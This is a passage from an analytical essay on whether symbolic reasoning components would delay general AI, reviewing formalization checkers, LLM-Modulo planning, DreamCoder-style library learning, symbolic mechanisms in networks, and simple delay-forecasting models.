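Many ordinary sentences have no single correct translation. Clark and Katz cite an audit of translation collections in which up to 48 percent of sentences had more than one legitimate formal reading. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. A better network may be able to infer the intended reading from context, but sometimes the speaker will have to clarify it.

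Clark and Katz built a checker for this problem out of older symbolic tools. A hand-written grammar of English generates the possible readings of a sentence, and an SMT solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the grammar can't handle the sentence, the checker gives no verdict. With the checker as a filter, every answer the system gave to logic problems was correct. The checker also helped models repair their bad translations. They fixed 4.8 percent without feedback, 22.8 percent with feedback, and 62.6 percent when they could read the closest permitted formula.

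This checker would catch the reversed refund rule, since no reading of "only" allows it, but it can't determine which of two permitted readings the speaker meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the underlying difficulty as circular, because verifying that a formal statement has the right meaning requires another formal statement already known to be right. In practice, a person has to resolve this by comparing the formula with what they want.

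People find this hard too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies the rules that determine who may open which files in a company's cloud storage. Administrators struggle to confirm that such rules permit exactly what they intend, whoever wrote them. The paper's tool describes in readable form which requests the rules allow, though administrators must still know which requests they want to allow. It raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of a review from 39 to 93 percent.

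For many tasks, nobody has a formal statement that a verifier could use. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave a secure job to look after her father. Software can check that her savings would last two years and that she has given the right notice. It can't check that the advice is good, because that depends on how she weighs her career against time with him, and she may not know this herself. Szeider's tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI: Solvers and LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a fair timetable, which anyone can describe in words but almost nobody can define with constraints.

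Writing more rules doesn't necessarily help. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told *Nature* that symbolic rules lose accuracy in subjects with many exceptions, and that engineers should use them only where they help.

Szeider also describes a research project that depended on choosing the right question. Claude Opus 4.5, with a solver and algebra software, was studying Latin squares, which are grids in which no symbol repeats in any row or column. The aim was to spread every pair of symbols equally far apart. The project took 30 sessions over six days, and 21 of those sessions reached dead ends. Progress came when the human researcher stopped looking for perfect balance and asked how small the imbalance could be. The model then noticed a pattern in the data and proved a lower bound in a six-minute session, and Lean verified the result. Lean's check covered the theorem, not whether the new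 question was better than the old one. A stronger model might have changed the question without the researcher's help, but it would have needed something other than a proof checker to recognise the improvement.

Another neural network could act as the judge. *Position* (2026), a paper defending symbolic checking, objects that a learned judge gives only probable assurance and sometimes accepts wrong answers. This objection is serious for air traffic control but matters less for career advice, where human advisers offer no guarantee either.

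### Who decides when to reason formally

A hybrid system has to decide whether a problem calls for formal reasoning, which tool suits it and whether to accept the result. Engineers call this control, and it is similar to a person knowing when to use a calculator. If the solver returns "uncertain" about Sam's refund, the system might look for another rule, ask Sam what he bought, or check its translation of the problem for errors.

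In the 2023 pipelines, people made most of these decisions in advance. Pan and colleagues assigned a solver to each type of problem and had the system fall back on plain-text reasoning whenever the formulas would not run. Cyc automates more of them. According to Lenat and Marcus, it has over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, and at each step the most efficient one that can make progress takes over. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team switched it off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. When Cyc was too slow at a new kind of task, the team often asked human experts how they avoided such lengthy reasoning, then wrote another specialised program. So choosing how to reason was difficult even within a purely symbolic system, and people solved that problem one subject at a time.

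Formal reasoning is often a waste of effort. According to *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), it will probably help only in a middle range of tasks, where the text states its constraints explicitly, a single answer from the network can't be trusted, and the system can catch translation errors before they do harm. If the network already answers accurately, translating the problem adds work and another source of error.

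Colelough thinks most of the remaining research is on control. He wants systems with metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct their own thinking, so that a "conductor" can oversee the neural and symbolic parts instead of having them take turns. He says AlphaGeometry does this well in a limited context. He told *Nature* that if a flexible conductor worked in any field of knowledge, "that would be AGI for me".

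If Colelough is right, the second premise is doubtful, because the last piece of integration is as hard as the whole problem. But his view does not by itself support a later date. If building the conductor amounts to building general AI, an estimate of when general AI will arrive already includes the time needed to build the conductor. The conductor also need not be symbolic. A language model that chooses when to call a tool is already a crude conductor, and how well it chooses depends on the network.

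Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 constraint problems described in English. The model could write and run Python programs that used a constraint solver, and it decided for itself what to try next. In one puzzle, the numbers grew to 20 digits and overflowed, so the model redesigned its formulas to carry digits, as in written addition. It solved all 101 problems, compared with about 70 percent for the best fixed workflow. An 800-line set of instructions worked no better than one of under 50 lines. On a sample of ten problems, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 87 percent of the time with the same software, which suggests that the ability to control a solver comes largely from the network.

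However, Szeider's team had first corrected 19 of the reference solutions and clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions. Almost a third of the problems had needed a person to settle what the question was. Every problem also suited a constraint solver, so the test measured how well the model used one but not whether it could tell when to use one.

### LLM-Modulo and the planning tests

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In 2024, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that language models can't plan reliably on their own but can contribute ideas. They proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo:

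1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Some are formal verifiers that check whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. Others, which may be language models, judge matters such as style.
3. If a critic finds a fault, a controller puts the criticism into a new prompt and the language model tries again.
4. The loop ends when the plan satisfies the critics or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

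Suppose the goal is to take a parcel from Paris to London by truck, and the model proposes driving to London and unloading. A verifier would report that unloading is impossible because the parcel was never in the truck. The next plan would probably begin by loading it. Any plan that passes the formal verifiers is correct according to the formal description of trucks and parcels. People have to make sure this description is right, although a language model can help them write it.

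LLM-Modulo was a response to poor planning by language models, and the best models have since become much better at it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with newer models) compares language models with classical planners, which are symbolic search programs. The test used 360 newly generated tasks in eight areas, including transport and block stacking. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of the test, random strings replaced all the meaningful names.

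| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best symbolic planner and did only slightly worse when the names in the tasks were replaced with random strings. It often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the strings, so earlier practice may have helped it, but it did nearly as well in areas it never recognised. These results contradict the view that a network needs separate search software to plan. Classical planners still need far less computation and are decisively better at finding the shortest plan. Gemini was also weak in some areas, such as tasks about planetary rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 and the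 classical planner LAMA solved 34.

The test didn't measure whether the models could translate problems into formal language, because Corrêa and colleagues gave them every task in PDDL. Someone had already decided what the actions were, when each was possible and what counted as success.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked smaller open models 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. They hardly improved answers about whether a situation could ever be reached, or which steps every successful plan must include. The researchers also gave the models files to record their search in, but of the eight models in which this setup worked, seven showed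 no gain in overall accuracy.

The largest model in that study had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies also measured different abilities, and a model can find a plan that works without being able to establish that no plan exists. Control requires some ability to recognise impossible goals, because without it a system can't determine when to stop searching.

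### Whether better networks will solve both problems

Defenders of the short-delay argument can answer that the network does the translating and the deciding, so both will improve as networks improve. If so, a forecast based on network progress already includes the time needed for that improvement, as with code interpreters.

For technical problems, the evidence supports them. The share of acceptable translations rose from 21 percent with GPT-5.2 to 83 percent with the newer models, on the same textbook statements and with the same judge. Sonnet 4.5 ran a constraint solver with very little guidance. Laboratories can also train models directly on translation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used a formal verifier's results as the reward for training a network to translate English into temporal logic. But a verifier that checks only form would reward both the correct refund rule and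 the reversed one, because both are well formed.

An AI could match humans at formalising problems and still make plenty of mistakes, so perfect translation isn't the right standard either. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) takes many of its error categories from a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students, who also mixed up connectives, dropped negations and swapped the order of names.

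Outside technical subjects, the reply is mostly extrapolation. None of these tests measures how well a model formalises a request for advice, a management decision or a choice between research questions. Such a test would be hard to build, since nobody could write the reference answers. Progress on textbook mathematics is weak evidence about these tasks. Their main obstacle is that nobody has decided exactly what success means, and more accurate translation doesn't solve that problem.

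Human advisers and managers rarely formalise such problems either. They ask questions, rely on judgement and perhaps use a spreadsheet for the money. A general AI could do the same, so the difficulty of translating these problems into logic need not delay it. But then solvers contribute little to a large part of human work, and the third premise is doubtful there. If networks still lack the judgement these tasks require, connecting them to a solver will not provide it.

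## Learning the abstractions that symbolic methods work on

A language model can translate a shop's refund policy into logic only because people already have the concepts of a refund and a receipt. The second half of the counter-reply concerns where such concepts come from. A solver or search program uses the vocabulary it is given, and critics argue that nobody knows how to make a machine form a good vocabulary in any subject. If they are right, what is missing is learned abstraction, the ability to form concepts, categories and reusable routines from experience instead of receiving them from a programmer. The third premise of the short-delay argument would then fail, because a laboratory could connect a solver in a day and still not supply that ability.

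### Writing the vocabulary by hand

Cyc is the largest attempt to write such a vocabulary by hand. Over thousands of person-years, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his team entered tens of millions of common-sense statements. They wanted to capture knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Cyc had some commercial customers, but it never became a general AI.

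People had to choose Cyc's concepts, and each new subject needed more concepts and more specialised reasoning programs. Repeating this work for every human occupation would take a laboratory a very long time, and extra computing power would do little to shorten it.

But Cyc's history shows how slowly people write vocabularies, which is weak evidence about how slowly machines would learn them. It also counts against the counter-reply, because Cyc had an enormous vocabulary and still fell far short of general AI, so symbolic methods must lack more than a vocabulary.

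### How one routine can shrink a search

A vocabulary matters because it determines how large a search has to be. Suppose a system that writes programs has 40 basic operations, called primitives, and the shortest program that solves a task uses six of them in a row. There are 40<sup>6</sup>, or about 4.1 billion, programs of that length. If the system gains one routine that does the work of three of those steps, it has 41 operations and the solution is only four steps long. There are 41<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.8 million, programs of that length, so the search is about 1,450 times smaller.

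Extra routines also have a cost, because each one adds another option at every step.

| Vocabulary | Length of the solution | Programs of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 40 primitives | 6 | 4.1 billion |
| 40 primitives and 1 useful routine | 4 | 2.8 million |
| 40 primitives, 1 useful routine and 199 useless ones | 4 | 3.3 billion |
| 40 primitives and 200 useless routines | 6 | 191 trillion |

One useful routine saves almost nothing when the library also holds 199 useless ones. So a system has to pick out the few routines that will help with later tasks, rather than store everything it has written. A programmer who supplies the right routines has solved much of the problem in advance.

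### DreamCoder's cycle

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that picks its own routines. It repeats three phases:

1. In the waking phase, the system receives a set of tasks, typically with a few examples of each, and searches for programs that solve them. A neural network ranks the programs to try first.
2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that several of them share, and adds the most useful pieces to its library.
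3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network on the programs it has found and on solutions to new problems, which it makes by combining library routines at random.

The abstraction phase needs a way of measuring usefulness. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

L(library) + Σ L(program<sub>i</sub> | library)

The first term is the length of the library. The second is the total length of all the programs when they can call library routines. Suppose a piece of code is 10 symbols long and occurs in 8 programs. Written out each time, it takes 80 symbols. As a library routine with a one-symbol name, it takes 10 symbols in the library and 1 in each program, or 18 in total. If it occurred in only one program, storing it would take 11 symbols instead of 10, so the system would leave it out of the library.

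Shared pieces are often hard to find. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number, but both apply a function to each item, an operation programmers call "map". Ellis and colleagues estimate that the two programs have about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rewritings. They devised a compact way to store these, which let DreamCoder search them in minutes and discover map.

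DreamCoder then builds new routines from earlier ones. While learning to process lists, it formed a routine that filters a list, used it to find the largest item, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest item, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has 5 function calls when written with the learned routines, but 32 when written with only the functions DreamCoder started with. DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues calculate that a brute-force search for the long version would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

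The library makes programs shorter, and the network leaves fewer options at each step. In the example with 41 operations, a network that narrowed each choice to five plausible ones would leave 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, programs to try. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that both contribute. The full system solved nearly all of the drawing and tower-building tasks, while no reduced or rival version solved more than 60 percent.

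DreamCoder also learned a vocabulary for physics. Starting with arithmetic and a few operations on lists, it learned 93 percent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Along the way it formed vector algebra concepts and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. This is close to a hybrid in the strong sense, because the system formed explicit, reusable rules that nobody had written for it.

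DreamCoder still needed a good deal of human help. In the physics test, people gave it numbers that already obeyed each law, so it never had to work out which quantities were worth measuring in a messy situation. It also learned a separate library for each domain. Ellis and colleagues write that common sense, language understanding and causal inference will require "much more innovation". Computing power may be a smaller obstacle. The experiment that used the most computing power, in which DreamCoder rebuilt the standard operations of list programming from a few primitives, took five days on 64 processors, which is very little for a large laboratory today.

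### What later library learning achieved

Researchers have since made the compression step faster and brought in language models. *VeriBase* (2026), an attempt to build reusable theorems for checking software, describes the main systems in its account of library learning. Stitch searches efficiently for pieces shared by a collection of programs. LILO uses a language model to help write the programs, compresses them with Stitch, and then automatically documents each new routine so that people can read the library.

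Giving a routine a readable description matters because a language model chooses routines partly by what their names mean. Gao and colleagues found this when they replaced variable names with single letters. LILO therefore uses concepts the language model has already learned from human writing. This makes library learning easier in familiar subjects, but it doesn't show that the system could form concepts nobody has yet described.

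The results in mathematics are mixed. DreamProver applies a similar cycle to proofs, turning its lemmas (intermediate results) into a library that it can use for new theorems. But *VeriBase* also cites a study of library learning in theorem proving that found little reuse of lemmas, and no measurable improvement once the researchers controlled for the amount of computing. So a larger library doesn't prove that a system has found better abstractions. Aryal's comparison of Lean proofs also suggests this, since OpenAI's model proved hundreds of results but shared much less between them than human contributors to Mathlib do.

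One possible reason is that compression favors routines that shorten existing programs, whereas people often form a concept before they know which problems they will meet. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies this situation and notes earlier work in which DreamCoder's method only partly accounted for how people reuse abstractions. DreamCoder can also end up with a poor library because it works from the particular solutions it happened to find. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) avoids this by searching for a library in which every task has some solution, although finding the library and the solutions together is a larger search problem.

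Researchers have begun to look beyond programming. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* applies the compression rule to events, which it treats as changes from one state to another, and claims to recover categories of action that the AI researcher Roger Schank had proposed. But a system can compress such events only after something has described them in terms of states. In *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) say that difficulties with training and scale have limited a related approach, in which networks train together with a symbolic reasoner, to simplistic problems.

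### The robot and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm on a block version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The first was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that receives camera images and a command and produces arm movements. The second was a hybrid that learned symbolic rules from demonstrations, used a classical planner to choose the moves, and used small neural networks to carry them out.

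The team at Tufts University further trained π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. They trained the hybrid on 50 demonstrations of stacking moves and no complete games. They also trained a second version of π0 to follow step-by-step instructions and gave it a correct plan during the tests.

| | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99 percent | 87 percent | 59.6 percent |
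| Three blocks | 95 percent | 34 percent | 0 |
| Four blocks, absent from training | 78 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and used about an eightieth as much energy as the extra training for π0. The figures for π0 exclude its earlier training. The hybrid also used about a tenth as much energy as π0 on each three-block attempt.

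The difference on three blocks is weaker evidence about abstraction than it seems. The shortest solution takes seven moves. If π0 succeeded at each move 87 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would finish 0.87<sup>7</sup>, or 38 percent, of its attempts, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation gives the hybrid 93 percent. π0's errors weren't independent, because many attempts failed early and most of the others went on to succeed. But Duggan and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to imprecise movements rather than a wrong order of moves. A correct plan didn't help the second version, which couldn't carry it out reliably.

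The four-block result is stronger evidence. Four blocks require fifteen correct moves instead of seven, so clumsiness alone would have left π0 with a success rate of about 12 percent. Its actual rate was zero, and both versions appeared to repeat the movements they had learned for three blocks. The hybrid applied its rules to the larger tower without further training.

The hybrid learned the rule about block sizes, but people prepared the data it learned from. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A person demonstrates a skill, labels it, and compares pictures to mark which demonstrations begin or end in the same situation. The system joins these into a map of situations and moves, and a solver looks for the simplest set of symbolic rules that would produce exactly that map. The method assumes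 that the map is complete and free of errors, so the solver can treat a missing move as a forbidden one.

The person supplies part of the abstraction by deciding which pictures show the same situation. Treating two pictures as equivalent means judging that the lighting and the exact position of a block don't matter, but that its place in the tower does. This is easy with three blocks on a table, but in a kitchen or a hospital, people might disagree about which situations are the same, and nobody could draw a complete map. The designers also chose a planner that works with objects and actions, and trained an object detector to find the blocks.

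The study is therefore good evidence that a hybrid can learn explicit rules from few examples, but only in a small world that people have already divided into situations. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomes the result but acknowledges that the model is purpose-built and that he wants a general system that can work out what each occasion requires. π0 is also not a good representative of neural networks as a whole. When GPT-5 was given pictures of the start and the goal and an explanation of the rules, 84 percent of its plans were optimal and the other 16 percent were invalid. It was less reliable than a classical planner, but it needed no demonstrations and no map.

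### Searching for programs on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can find a rule that its designers did not anticipate. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules use concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and a typical attempt takes a little over two minutes.

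François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, has long argued that solving its puzzles calls for program search. A network that learns by small adjustments to its weights normally needs many examples, and each puzzle gives only a few. A short program is easier to identify from so few, because most wrong programs fail on two or three examples. Since the number of possible programs is enormous, Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search, much as the policy network guides AlphaGo's search. His proposal therefore needs a stock of operations to combine and a network that can predict which ones are likely to help.

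Early program search on ARC-AGI-1 used operations written by people. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, combined such operations on grids and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. In newer systems, a language model writes the programs, so the operations come from the network and an ordinary programming language. ARC Prize gave its second-place paper award for 2025 to Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer for one such system, in which the language model also improves itself.

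But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team in the 2025 contest, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by building on test-time training, which continues to adjust a network's weights while it works on a puzzle. The team also made heavy use of synthetic data, in effect giving the network practice on many artificial puzzles rather than a better way to search for programs.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program from 2026 that solves puzzles by search, without a neural network. AlexNot breeds candidate programs, keeps those that describe the examples most compactly, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest changes. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this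 score with the top three of 2025, but those came from private puzzles, which can be harder to prepare for.

Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's network and scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03 percent, so the symbolic program probably solved some puzzles that the network missed, though the two scores may not come from the same set of puzzles. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. People wrote AlexNot's pattern-matchers, which contain the near-universal human concepts that ARC-AGI relies on. AlexNot is therefore good evidence that search is effective and takes little compute when it has a suitable vocabulary, but little evidence that a machine can find that vocabulary.

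General-purpose language models have now scored far above these results on related tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the newer ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness. No one has reported that either developer had to add a separate library of grid concepts. A supporter of Chollet could answer that the models now do something like guided program search in their reasoning. If so, they learned the concepts and how to guide the search together in training.

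### World models written as code

Marcus considers internal models of the world the most important missing component, and some systems from 2026 write such models as programs. A world model predicts what will happen after an action. A model written as code can contain a rule such as "smelting uses up one piece of fuel", which applies to every furnace and every piece of fuel.

*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) combines executable rules with a language model's predictions. In a test on an online shop, the language model suggests what will follow each possible click, and the rules help score how plausible each suggestion is. On medium-difficulty moves in PlanCraft, a test of crafting items as in Minecraft, the combination was right 96.6 percent of the time with one language model, compared with 93.1 percent for the language model alone and 86.8 percent for the rules alone. Training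 a network on more examples didn't always help. It lowered one Llama model's accuracy at smelting from 54.7 to 31.3 percent, perhaps because the training overwrote what it had learned about furnaces.

The improvement over the network alone is small, and a crafting game already consists of distinct items with exact recipes. Astra did something similar when it wrote programs for the guards in the ARC-AGI-3 maze game, which is more impressive because the model had to discover the rules by playing. Both examples weaken the claim that symbolic tools need a hand-written vocabulary. But neither includes a vague concept, such as a colleague being offended, that nobody knows how to write a rule for.

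### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

Browning and LeCun argued in *Noema* in 2022 that a network can learn symbol manipulation from data. If so, it may also be able to form the vocabulary of abstractions it manipulates, in which case it would not need a separate library of routines. Their argument was mostly a prediction at the time, but researchers have since looked for symbol-manipulating mechanisms inside trained networks.

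*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta, on sequences such as "lamp river lamp", which follows the pattern ABA, and "lamp river river", which follows ABB. After two complete sequences with the same pattern but different words, the model had to finish a third. The words were random, so their meanings gave no clue, but the model was right 95 percent of the time. Marcus had used the same kind of pattern in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules over variables.

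The researchers traced the answer through the model's attention heads, small components that each bring information from earlier words into the processing of a later one. They found three stages:

1. Some heads compare the words within an example and represent each word by its role, A or B.
2. Others use the sequence of roles in the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. A last group finds the word that has this role in the current example and passes it on as the answer.

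The second stage works on roles instead of words, and the third resembles a program looking up the value of a variable. To test whether the heads caused the answers, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. When they copied the activity of certain heads from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the other role. As they switched off the most involved heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least involved heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost none were left.

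This is direct evidence that a network trained on text can form something like variables and bindings, two of the four elements that Marcus says such networks lack. It also supports his view that reasoning needs them. But the variables are imperfect. Yang and colleagues found that the role representations still carried traces of the particular words, which might explain why a model's reasoning, like a person's, can depend on a problem's subject matter.

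Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern to find out what produces these mechanisms. To measure them, they calculated the average internal activity for role A and for role B, written e<sub>A</sub> and e<sub>B</sub>. They then changed a network's activity z at the decisive word to

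z − e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub>

If the network stores the role as a separate variable, this should make it answer as though the word had role B. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it answers this way.

| Different words in training | Different rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 percent |
| 100 | 10 | 95 percent |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100 percent |

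Variety in the training data mattered far more than the design of the network. When the data contained few words, the networks could solve the task using simple statistics about those words, and some developed the symbolic mechanism only after much longer training. The mechanism appeared even in multilayer perceptrons, the type of network that failed Marcus's digit-copying test, where the last digit never varied in the training data.

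These findings support the short-delay argument. Laboratories already train on increasingly varied data for other reasons, so if variety produces symbol-like mechanisms, they are already supplying part of what critics say is missing. But the patterns in these experiments depend only on whether two words are the same. The small networks trained on thousands of examples of that one relation, and a mechanism for "same as the first" is much simpler than a concept such as "owes a favour". The small networks also applied the rule by a different internal method from Llama's, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

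### Telling abstraction from broad training

A network may succeed because it has formed a general concept, or because its training included something close to almost every question people ask it. Ordinary test scores can't distinguish between these explanations. This problem arises with NVARC's artificial puzzles, because a large enough set of practice puzzles will include most of the ideas a test designer can think of.

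Li and Webb used a better test, which keeps the rule but reverses the clues that usually go with it. In some of their training sets, certain words appeared only in role A and others only in role B, so a network could get the right answer by memorising each word's role. The researchers then swapped the roles at test time. When all the words had fixed roles in training, networks trained on only 100 words and two rules failed this test, although they did well on ordinary test questions. Networks with larger vocabularies passed, so they must have learned more than the links between words and roles.

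Another check is to give the system a larger problem. A system that has the concept behind the Tower of Hanoi can go from three blocks to four, as the Tufts hybrid did. This check works only if the system wasn't trained on four blocks, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model was. Researchers can also intervene inside a network, as Yang and colleagues did, but so far they have traced only very simple relations this way.

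None of these tests measures whether a system can form a new concept and then benefit from it, as DreamCoder did with its nth-largest routine. Researchers could test this by inventing a series of games that share an unfamiliar idea and counting how many attempts a model needs to learn each one. A model that had formed the idea should need far fewer attempts for the tenth game than for the first, and fewer than for a tenth game built on a different idea. The model would have to keep what it learned from one game to the next, in its weights, its notes or a library of code.

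Broad training may be enough for much of what general AI has to do, because most human occupations are extensively documented in writing. It would be least adequate in research, where progress sometimes depends on a concept that no training data contains. A general AI would have to come up with such concepts at least as often as human researchers do.

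## How much delay a missing component adds to a forecast

Suppose networks can't form new concepts as well as human researchers can, and a laboratory would need ten years to build a component that can. This might delay general AI by less than ten years, because laboratories have other problems to solve in the meantime. The delay depends on how long those problems take and on whether laboratories can work on them and the component at the same time. The fourth premise of the short-delay argument is that they can.

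### Calculating the delay

Let S be the number of years until everything else that general AI needs is ready, H the number of years until the hybrid component is ready, and I the number of years it takes to integrate them once both exist. If the work goes on side by side, general AI arrives after

max(S, H) + I

years, where max means the larger of the two. If general AI didn't need the component, it would arrive after S years. The added delay is therefore

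max(0, H − S) + I

| S | H | I | General AI arrives after | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 years | 1 year |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 16 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 15 | 1 | 21 years | 1 year |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 11 years | 5 years |

If a missing component takes 15 years to build alongside the other work and one more year to integrate, it adds ten years to the forecast of someone who otherwise expects general AI in six years, but only one year to the forecast of someone who expects it in twenty. So the neurosymbolic critique makes the most difference to people with short timelines. Integration time adds to the delay in full, however long the other work takes, so the second premise matters even when the component is easy to build.

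Nobody knows H, and a single best guess can make the delay look too small. Suppose H is equally likely to be 3 or 15 years, S is 6 years and I is 1 year. Using the average H of 9 years gives a delay of 4 years. But the delays for 3 and 15 years are 1 and 10 years, which average 5.5. The average delay is longer because a late component holds up everything else, while an early one saves no time, since the laboratory still has to wait for the rest.

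### Allowing for doubt about the critique

Most people are unsure whether general AI needs the component at all. A forecaster who gives this a probability of c can combine two forecasts, one for each possibility:

P(general AI by year t) = (1 − c) × P(by t if networks are enough) + c × P(by t if the component is necessary)

Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of general AI within ten years at 50 percent if neural networks alone are enough. If a symbolic component is also necessary, the first expects a short delay and lowers the chance to 45 percent, while the second expects a long one and lowers it to 15 percent.

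| Probability that the component is necessary | Forecaster who expects a short delay | Forecaster who expects a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 48.5 percent | 39.5 percent |
| 60 percent | 47 percent | 29 percent |
| 100 percent | 45 percent | 15 percent |

If the first forecaster completely changed her mind about the critique, her forecast would move by only five points. The critique matters a great deal for the second forecaster, but he should use the 15 percent figure only if he is certain the critique is right. If he is 60 percent sure that networks alone will fail, his forecast should be 29 percent.

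### Whether the other work can continue

The formula assumes the fourth premise, which would be false if some of the other work had to wait for the component. For example, if a general AI has to store what it learns as explicit rules, engineers may be unable to design its long-term memory until they know what form the rules will take. Suppose two of the six years of other work depend on the component. If H is 3, the delay doesn't change, because the component is ready before the other four years of work are finished. If H is 15, general AI arrives after 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 years, and the delay grows from 10 years to 12. If all the other work had to wait, even the three-year component would cause a delay of four years.

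If Marcus is right to doubt that language models should stay at the core, laboratories might have to rebuild most of the system to integrate symbolic components, and an estimate of one year for I would be far too low.

So far, work on interpreters and proof checkers has happened alongside other progress, which supports the fourth premise. But the symbolic software was ready before that work began, so these cases are weak evidence about a component that researchers still have to invent.

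The two kinds of work can also compete for money and people. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reports Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn funding away from other approaches. In the formula, this means that work that shortens S lengthens H. With S at 6 and I at 1, raising H from five years to between ten and fifteen increases the delay from one year to between five and ten. But Chollet's estimate can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI.

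### Alexander's argument from past breakthroughs

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if language models can't become general AI, it doesn't follow that general AI is too far off to worry about. He accepts for the sake of argument that general AI needs a new paradigm (a new basic approach), and asks how large the change would have to be and how often changes of that size happen.

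He lists the discoveries that led to today's language models, including modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. He says sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with language models and transformers, so the missing discovery might be about as big as the transformer.

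Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects a discovery of similar size in about nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. For a discovery as large as deep learning, he expects a wait of about sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance of one within five.

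The figures follow from treating today as a random moment in the wait between two breakthroughs. Let s be the years since the last one, and let f be the fraction of the whole wait that has passed. If every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then

P(remaining wait is longer than t) = s / (s + t)

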